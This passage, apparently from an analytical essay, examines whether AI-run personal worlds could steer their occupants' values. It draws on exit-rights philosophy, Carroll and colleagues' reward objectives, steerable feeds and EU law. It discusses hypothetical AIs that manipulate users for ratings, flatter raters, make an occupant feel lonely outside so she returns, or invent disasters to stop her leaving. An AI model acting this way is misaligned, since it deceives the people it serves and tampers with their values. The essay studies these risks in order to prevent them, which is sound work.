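This gives h = 3/7, or about 43%. Most people end up in the worlds that weaken the wish to leave, although movers prefer the other kind by three to one.

Yampolskiy recommends against evolutionary competition between worlds because it could set superintelligent AIs against each other. Avoiding competition would also remove the selection for worlds that are good at keeping people. But competition for members made Nozick's communities answerable to them, so without it an occupant's threat to leave would have little effect.

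### Leaving when the wish to leave has changed

Political philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem in human communities. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where each island is a group that lives by its own rules. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that this lets people live by their beliefs "whether these were freely chosen or not". Those who won't follow a group's rules can leave or be excluded.

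Kukathas regards the right to leave as the individual's only fundamental right. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) quotes him as writing that "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free". In his view, freedom depends on whether people may act on the preferences they have. By this standard, the occupant of a personal world is free if she may leave it, however she came to want to stay.

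Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues for realistic rights of exit, meaning rights that people can use in practice. Girls in some groups get less schooling than boys and marry young, and their families raise them to see marriage and obedience as their purpose. The women with the most reason to leave may therefore be the least able to do so.

Fagan makes a similar objection and distinguishes three things that can hold a person back. A community may forbid what she wants to do. It may allow it but punish her for it, for example by banishing her. Or acting differently may require her to become someone she hardly recognizes. Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women have the same legal right to divorce as anyone else, but for some of them being a wife is so much a part of who they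 are that leaving is barely conceivable.

A personal world could remove the first two obstacles entirely by providing a clearly marked exit, with a free flat and a generous income waiting outside. The third obstacle would remain, and the occupant might not experience it as an obstacle. The women in Fagan's example suffer and know it, so better schooling, money or a refuge could help them. An occupant whose AI has led her to accept her present life would say she has nothing to escape from. Realistic exit rights protect people who want to leave and can't, but they do much less for people who would have wanted to leave if their world hadn't changed them.

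Affection can also keep people from leaving. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese woman who longed to escape the customs of her country. She wrote that she could have broken with tradition if she hadn't loved her parents so much. An AI could create a bond like this on purpose. An occupant tired of her world might stay for a daughter who existed only there.

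The best reason for accepting Kukathas's standard is that no unpopular religion would be safe if outsiders could dismiss people's contentment because of how they were brought up. That reason is weaker in a world with one occupant. Toleration protects groups of people who live together according to their consciences, and restricting how an AI may influence one person doesn't break up any such group. Someone could therefore agree with Kukathas about religious groups and still want strict limits on the AI.

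Someone who leaves also needs somewhere to go. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* proposes supplementing exit rights with ways into the wider society. If most people had moved into personal worlds, an occupant who left might find few people to join.

Fagan suggests that women who object to an arranged marriage may do so partly because they have encountered another culture. If so, contact with other cultures can give people the wish to leave as well as somewhere to go. People in Yampolskiy's personal worlds could get some of this contact by visiting each other's worlds, unless their own AIs had taught them to find those worlds unpleasant.

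### Why people might choose virtual lives anyway

In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher thinks work makes most people miserable and sees a world without it as an opportunity. Once machines do the work, people could spend their time inventing and playing games and exploring virtual realities more absorbing than today's. He argues that this could allow idealized forms of human flourishing, and he sees virtual worlds as a promising way to realize Nozick's framework.

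Virtual worlds would fix several problems that Nozick admitted his framework would have on Earth. Moving between real communities takes time and money, neighbouring communities get into disputes, and too few people may want a particular way of life to form a community around it. In a virtual world, someone could join a medieval monastery and leave it the same day.

Nozick's experience machine, which critics of virtual life often cite, is mainly about contact with reality. Preference drift is a separate problem, because a person's values could drift just as far in entirely real surroundings.

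Drift poses a different problem for Danaher's case. Chess doesn't change its rules when a player gets discouraged, so she can find out whether it suits her, as Nguyen did with rock climbing. A world that keeps adjusting to its occupant can make her lose interest in chess or let her win just often enough to keep playing. Danaher's argument is therefore strongest for worlds with fairly stable rules that people choose between and share, and weaker for a single world that rewrites itself around one person.

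Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme future in which technology lets people redesign their minds. They could, for example, rid themselves of boredom or give themselves a strong desire to master some pointless skill. Keeping their values would then be as much a decision as changing them, so defenders of personal worlds can reasonably argue that people would have no natural course of development for an AI to disrupt.

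But it matters whether the occupant or her AI decides to change her preferences. Someone who gives herself a love of embroidery because her days feel empty has a reason for the change that she can state and later reconsider. If her AI gives her the same love because embroiderers report high satisfaction, she has no such reason of her own. Bostrom also suggests that some purposes could survive even if machines do everything better, because those purposes depend on other people. A friend may want a poem written by you, and a tradition may need people to carry it on. Isolated worlds would offer fewer purposes of this kind.

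### Every upbringing shapes values

Defenders can reply more generally that nobody chooses the influences that formed them. Ann may love villages because she grew up in one. Fagan describes the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's view that a culture shapes both people's values and the standards they use to deliberate. As with Ruth's early ambition, if outside influence were enough to discredit a value, there would be nothing authentic for the AI to corrupt.

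This reply defeats the complaint that an AI would influence a world's occupant at all, but it doesn't show that all influences are equally acceptable. A critic can answer that a culture consists of many uncoordinated influences, while a personal world has one system working on one person.

Simple arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose 100 people each push a child one unit towards ambition or towards contentment, independently and at random. Their pushes mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net push of about 10 units, the square root of 100. If one system directs all 100 people, it can move her 100 units. Giving an occupant more neighbours would not make their influences cancel out, because they would all work towards the same objective.

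However, real influences are rarely independent. Parents choose schools that agree with them, and neighbours read the same newspapers. If the correlation between any two of the 100 pushes is only 0.1, the typical total is √(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1), or about 33 units. A strict sect that controls its members' schooling, friendships and marriages could come much closer to 100. Culture and a personal world therefore differ in degree, and some human communities shape their members almost as strongly as a personal world would. That seems right, since many people already worry about children who grow up in closed sects, for much the same reasons that Okin gives.

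Influences that no one coordinates can also be bad. A boy can learn cruelty from a neighbourhood where no one planned to teach it. An AI might give him patient teachers and friends who keep their promises, and he would have good reason to be grateful. Identifying and changing one AI's aims would also be easier than reforming a neighbourhood. A fair comparison has to set a personal world against the life the person would otherwise have had, and for some people that life would be worse, even by the values they hold now.

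The critic's answer is more convincing if it also considers how the AI uses feedback. A mother who wants her son to love the piano may pay for lessons and praise his playing, but she has a job and perhaps other children, and she will probably give up after a few years of tears. A school teaches the same lesson to thirty pupils. Advertisers do test which messages work, but they compete with each other and usually want people to buy something rather than change who they are. The AI in a personal world could keep trying different approaches on one person until something worked, with no rival to undo the result.

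Parents and teachers usually also want the child to manage without them eventually. They expect her to leave home and disagree with them about some things, and many are proud when she does. An AI that tries to raise a satisfaction signal has no such aim unless its designers add one. The comparison with upbringing therefore suggests that a personal world could be acceptable only if the AI behaves more like a good parent than an optimizer of its occupant's ratings.

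### Predicting what people will want

A writer on an AI safety forum questions whether anyone could say in advance which preferences separate worlds would satisfy. People who expect a good future from superintelligent AI tend to assume that it will be much better at giving people what they want, and that people will want roughly what they want now. The writer thinks the second assumption will stop being true within decades. Tailored persuasion could start changing what people want as soon as such AI exists, and drugs, brain implants and genetic engineering could follow. Once values are easy to change, people's current values are a poor guide to what they will value later.

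The writer compares an AI that both follows and shapes people's values to a self-driving car programmed to drive wherever a weathervane on its front points. The car's own movement affects the vane. Values in such a system might freeze or swing back and forth. They might also drift without limit, with each generation approving the next small change, until people today would completely reject them.

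This complicates the repair suggested earlier, having the AI aim for what Ann would want after long reflection. She might reach one answer if she reflected at entry and another if she reflected twenty years later. The inaction baseline is no easier to determine. The writer doubts that even a superintelligent AI could work out how people's values would have developed in the same society without the AI, because the society depends on it. Similarly, Ann would have no personal world to develop in without the AI. The AI could estimate how she would have changed in some other life, but someone would have to choose which life.

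Critics on the forum reply that a superintelligent AI would foresee the drift and prevent it. One adds that learning new facts should change only people's means, never their ultimate ends, so the AI could safely lock those ends in place. But foreseeing drift gives an AI a reason to stop it only if the AI is designed to care about its occupant's earlier values, rather than to follow whatever she wants at the time. Locking in her ultimate ends would also require the AI to know what they are. Ann may not know whether she loves villages for their own sake or for the company, and an AI that guessed wrong would preserve the wrong thing.

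The forum writer would worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars, with isolated groups changing in different directions, because any given value would probably survive in some of them. Personal worlds could offer the same protection without anyone leaving Earth. Suppose 1,000 occupants share Ann's love of village life and each has only a 1% chance of keeping it. If their worlds change them independently, the chance that all of them lose it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If one model runs all the worlds and moves everybody in the same direction, that chance could be as high as 99%. Even with independent worlds, though, about 990 of the 1,000 would lose their love of village life, so the value would probably survive but most of the people who held it would not keep it.

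## Can a world adapt to its occupant without steering them?

Whether occupants keep a value depends heavily on their AIs' objectives. Nobody has found an objective that lets an AI adapt to people while reliably avoiding changes they would object to. Designers can still limit the steering, for example by letting occupants overrule what the AI has inferred about them. But many of the proposed limits require comparing occupants with how they would have developed otherwise, and there is no such baseline for someone who has always lived in a personal world.

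### Six other ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Real-time reward can lead an AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and initial reward can lead it to keep him one. The other six each use different preferences to judge the AI's actions. The table uses the scores given earlier to apply them, over ten steps, to Bob while he still dislikes conspiracy theories and to Diana while she is tired and on the couch. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

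| Objective | Whose preferences score each moment | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Nudges her |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been by then without the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
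| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, ignoring everything later | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

The case for final reward is that people judge best in hindsight, once they have had time to refine what they want. But the AI can then ignore any objection it can talk the person out of. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile for the AI even over a single step, instead of three, because only his converted self scores the outcome. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people compare finished answers. A model can win those comparisons by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding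 information. A yearly satisfaction survey in a personal world would have the same weakness.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the standard develop as the person would have. The AI maximizes

Σ Σ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), adding over all times t and all cognitive states θ

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 used a similar idea. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, a chatbot with this objective would stop encouraging them at about the same time. If he never would have, it keeps encouraging them, so it can't help him become wiser than he would have been anyway. It can also push people into lives they hate. The man who longed to be a poet would have gone on longing if left alone, so the AI keeps encouraging him long after he has become a poet and regretted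 it.

Constrained real-time reward lets the AI please the person as they are at each moment, but only if their cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without the AI. Those states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so an AI that followed the rule strictly could not teach anyone about opera, correct a mistake or cheer someone up. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues worked through, doing nothing was the only policy that qualified.

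Myopic reward removes the AI's incentive to change someone for the sake of later reward, but it still permits clickbait. It also makes the AI less useful, since Diana will never get past the unpleasant first nudge. And if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, a myopic AI keeps supplying them because he likes them now.

Privileged reward scores everything by one set of preferences the designers consider correct, such as what the person would want after long reflection. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designers choose well. Privileged reward is the only one of the six that can treat both Bob and Diana as most people would wish, but this depends on someone having already decided to trust the sceptical Bob and the energetic Diana. Even then, the AI may lead people away from the preferences it is optimising for, as with the poet.

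Unambiguous desirability, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, gives every version of the person a veto. The AI may follow a policy π only if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ the person could reach

where EU is the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for some version of the person without making it worse for another. No version of the person can then expect to be worse off than if the AI had done nothing, a guarantee that none of the other objectives offers. But the tired Diana loses 110 points from a single nudge, so she vetoes it.

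This rule would become stricter in a personal world. An AI that could produce almost any state of mind would have to satisfy almost every possible self, including selves nobody would want to become. If it could turn the woman who asked to understand opera into someone who despised music, that self's scores would count against the lessons, even though the AI did not intend to create it.

### What follows from the failures

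Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Designers must therefore accept a system that often does nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The examples prove that these eight objectives can fail, but they don't rule out a better one. They also assume that the AI knows exactly what people want and how they will change. A real system would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder.

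People can have preferences about how they change, and these might separate Diana from Bob. Diana may want to become someone who enjoys exercise, even while she hates each nudge, whereas Bob has no wish to become a believer. The model leaves such preferences out, since people in it can score events but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these preferences explicitly. An AI could then count Diana's wish in favour of nudging her, though designers would still have to stop it from changing that wish.

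Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help their friends without any theory of how to weigh past and future selves. They compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, which societies have learned to manage despite having no perfect method. However, when a friend goes too far, someone else in the person's life usually pushes back, whereas no one would push back against the AI in a personal world.

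### Influence compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence requires an inaction baseline, as do natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability. With a feed, researchers can at least approximate this baseline by switching the feed off or choosing items at random, because the user still has a life outside it. In a lifelong personal world, it isn't clear what inaction would mean, because even the occupant's neighbours might stop moving if the AI stopped acting.

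Suppose Cleo, who chose a wilderness, values company at 3 out of 10 when she enters and at 4 ten years later. She would have reached 6 if she had stayed outside, and fallen to 1 if the AI had built the same wilderness and never adjusted it. The AI has lowered her rating by 2 points compared with life outside, but raised it by 3 compared with the fixed wilderness. An AI that had to match a baseline would therefore have to make her value company more if its designers had chosen life outside as the baseline, and less if they had chosen the fixed wilderness.

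Both baselines are reasonable but hypothetical. The life Cleo would have had outside also becomes harder to estimate every year, because it would have included jobs, friendships and illnesses that nobody can reconstruct. Someone born in a personal world would have no earlier life to project from.

Carroll and colleagues say that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define. This advice is sensible but hard to apply here, because the cautious option in their framework is usually inaction, which nobody can define in this case. A designer could decide not to build the world, but that gives no guidance to an AI already running one.

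### Substitutes for the missing baseline

Cleo could spend a month outside her world every year, among people her AI had not chosen. This would reveal changes in her preferences that depend on constant reinforcement. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study, for example, shifted towards personal concerns but shifted back within the same session. The month would not reveal lasting changes, such as those in X users who gave up the algorithm but kept their opinions and still followed the accounts it had led them to. If Cleo came back with the same preferences, she might have matured in her world, or her AI might have thoroughly remade her.

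An AI with a stake in her return could also spoil the test. Flattering chatbots left people less satisfied with human company, and an AI could similarly make her feel lonely during a month outside, so that her homesickness would look like evidence that the world suited her.

Visits to other worlds could detect narrowing. If Cleo once enjoyed cities and now can't follow a conversation in Ben's city, something has changed, even if she has never complained. Somebody other than her AI would need to choose the visits, preferably at random, because the AI could otherwise send her to the worst cities it knew. Visits would not reveal changes common to all the worlds.

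Researchers could randomly assign people to worlds that adjust every day, once a year or never, and then compare their values. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/d² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.12, the size of the shift in political opinion on X, would require about 1,100 in each. The average difference could be zero even if every occupant had changed a great deal, because changes in opposite directions, like those of the two sisters who drifted apart over religion, would cancel out. Researchers would therefore also have to compare how spread out people's values were.

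Cleo also can't learn from an average what happened to her. If she were a software emulation, researchers could run a copy of her in the fixed wilderness and compare the two. That would give her something close to a baseline of her own, but it would mean putting another person through ten years in a worse world just to get a measurement.

People outside could notice changes that occupants cannot. An old friend might see that Cleo no longer asks questions. But Ruth looked the same at thirty-five whether her AI had steered her or she had learned by trying, so a friend could not tell which had happened just from meeting her. An investigator with the AI's records might be able to tell by applying Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering. Whether the change was bad would still be a matter of judgment. If Cleo had lost her faith, a secular relative might see growth in what a devout one would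 call damage.

### Letting people say what they want

An AI could avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what they want. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook users can now add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot. Meta announced the controls on October 13. The company says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines what people write with existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*).

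*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind similar controls on Instagram. The system also runs on Facebook. A language model uses a person's recent activity to propose interests in plain words, such as "Reality TV". The system checks each interest against what the person watched or did, then displays some of those that pass. The person can delete any of them or add new ones. The system stores these edits separately from the interests it infers, and an edit overrides later inferences until the person changes it.

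When a person adds a new interest, the system has to do more than store the request. It has to search for matching videos, help them rank against the kinds of videos the person already watches, and sometimes reserve places for them near the top of the feed. Guo and colleagues removed these parts one after another in a randomized experiment. Same-day delivery of matching videos fell by 13.7 percentage points without the special search, 11.1 without the reserved places and 8.7 without the help in ranking. These figures depend partly on the order of removal. A text box that only passed people's words to an ordinary recommender would probably be much less effective.

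In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. This is good evidence that the system can describe people's interests, but it can't show where those interests came from, since Bob the believer would also rate "conspiracy theories" as accurate.

A feed can also rely much more heavily on stated wishes. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025; presented at the CHI conference in 2026) describes such a system, built at Princeton for the social network Bluesky. Users say what kind of feed they want. A language model suggests sources and rules, which users can edit, then scores each post against the rules. Users also choose how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

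Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Many found posts they would otherwise have missed or got rid of ones they disliked. One participant was glad to like a post without worrying that the feed would fill with similar ones. Four people put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were content after minor edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either abandoned it or built another. Separate reviewers judged 70% of a sample of posts relevant and thought 7% should have been excluded.

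The study consisted of interviews with a few enthusiasts and didn't test whether anyone's preferences changed, but it suggests that many people won't keep correcting a system for long. That matters more in a personal world, where an occupant would have to supervise her neighbours, work and weather as well as her reading. If she stopped, the AI would go back to guessing what she wants.

Companies also have commercial reasons to limit how much users' requests count. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments in which roughly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a film recommender that accepts written requests, uses a single number to balance what users ask for against what they are likely to engage with. The researchers set it to strongly favour requests, but a company could favour engagement instead without changing the controls users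 see.

### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Trattner asks what should happen when someone's later behaviour contradicts an instruction they gave. Suppose a friend is having tests for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything you can find about it. The results are reassuring, and you ask your feed to drop the subject. A month later you finish one video about the illness. You might have watched to the end because you were interested again, or because the video frightened you.

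Platforms differ in how much control they give users and how long it lasts. In Guo and colleagues' system, when a person deletes an interest, the deletion stays in force whatever they watch later. However, the videos people watch still train the wider recommender, and most of its internal picture of them stays hidden. Deleted interests reappear less often, but the system isn't guaranteed to keep them out. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove subjects entirely. On Threads, users can write "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post, and the feed then adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*.

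Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer request to show less of something could adapt to the user's behaviour. Platforms should also explain what they will show instead. Outsiders could check whether an excluded topic returned early.

This would stop an AI from treating every lapse as a change in preferences, but Alice's case is harder. She told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then deliberately asked for some. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, she can't protect herself against her weaker moments. Holding her to the original instruction brings back the problem with initial reward, which serves only the preferences she started with. An expiry date is a reasonable compromise, since Alice could bind herself for six months and then decide again.

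But the instruction may itself influence what she decides then. Someone who asks for more painting sees a lot of it, and her responses teach the system to supply more. Someone who bans football for a year sees nothing that might revive her interest. Both will probably renew their requests, and an observer could take this as proof that they knew what they wanted.

Stated wishes can drift for other reasons too. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An AI that asks an occupant what she wants must pick one of these methods, and her answer may partly reflect the method. A list of inferred interests also suggests what kinds of things to ask for. Threads users can repost somebody else's request and apply it to their own feed, so a wish can spread from person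 to person.

People ask for things they know about. After twenty years, most of what an occupant knows about will have come from her world, so even a perfectly obedient AI would be fulfilling wishes it had helped to create. An occupant may also not want the AI to follow her requests exactly. One participant in the *CTRL-Rec* study wrote a detailed request, then decided to be vaguer because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for. She was leaving room for the system to surprise her, but a vaguer request also gives the system more room to steer her.

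### Limiting how people's values change

Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as the task of governing how people's values form over time. They call this "constructive alignment". The AI tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole course of events, but only in ways that respect five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not put the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values into too much conflict.
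- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must not end up regretting what happened too much.
- **Bounded influence:** it may move the person's preferences only so far from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not add to factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- **Empowerment:** the less sure it is of the person's preferences, the more it must keep their options open.

Ruth's case shows why one constraint would not be enough. When her AI steered her away from composing, her coherence improved because her ambition no longer conflicted with her taste for easy evenings. Reflective endorsement would not catch the steering either, because it relies on the final self, as final reward does, and Ruth endorses her new life at thirty-five. Epistemic integrity would help if the cancelled rehearsals had left her with a false belief about string quartets. It would also rule out letting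 occupants forget that they live in a simulation, if forgetting affected what they wanted. But if the AI only made the piano tunes more delightful, Ruth might have no false beliefs, and epistemic integrity would not protect her.

Empowerment might protect her at first, while the AI was still unsure what she wanted. But in the closed world modelled earlier, the AI's picture of its occupant soon became accurate because the occupant had changed to match it. An AI in that position would be confident about what she wanted, so the constraint would loosen when she most needed it.

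That leaves bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance at each step between the person's expected preferences under the AI and under a baseline policy, then require that

Σ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

where B is the AI's total budget for influence. Because the distances add up, a lasting change costs more than a brief one. A budget of 1,460 would let an AI hold someone 4 points from the baseline for a year of daily steps, or 0.1 points from it for forty years. That would protect occupants from lasting manipulation, but it would also restrict lasting growth.

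Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the distance at each step, intending to limit speed. As written, the cap limits how far the person may be from the baseline, so the AI could still move them all the way to the cap in a day. To limit speed, the rule would need to cap how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

Measuring influence through expected preferences can also miss some of it. If an AI is equally likely to make Cleo 3 points more sociable or 3 points less, her expected preference stays the same and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probabilities of every path her preferences might take instead of comparing average preferences.

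The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil's development with what a human tutor would have achieved. A personal world could use a similar standard, such as the influence of an ordinary town or a good friend. People could then debate how much influence a decent companion should have, instead of trying to work out how Cleo would have turned out, which nobody can do. They would not all agree, and a town that suits Ann would be a strange standard for Cleo.

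Kanwal and Tran present these constraints as one possible set and leave the limits, the baseline and the measures of distance open. They also accept that staying close to a baseline would be wrong for someone whose life was heading towards addiction or violence. Their most useful suggestion for personal worlds may be that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, from none for a calculator to the strictest for an AI that chose all of someone's neighbours.

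### What European law would reach

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if this impairs their ability to make informed decisions and is likely to cause significant harm. It could cover an AI that invented disasters to keep an occupant from leaving. It would be much harder to apply to Ruth's AI, which changed her through years of pleasant invitations and left her content.

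As Trattner explains, Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations and any ways to influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Neither article gives everyone a right to a full reset. Voluntary guidelines from 2025 recommend permanent resets for minors, and a planned Digital Fairness Act may address unfair personalization. These rules were written for services that spread content to the public, so they might not apply to a private world generated for one person. If Article 38 did apply, the company would have to offer a world that didn't adapt to its occupant's profile, which could also serve as one of the missing comparison groups.
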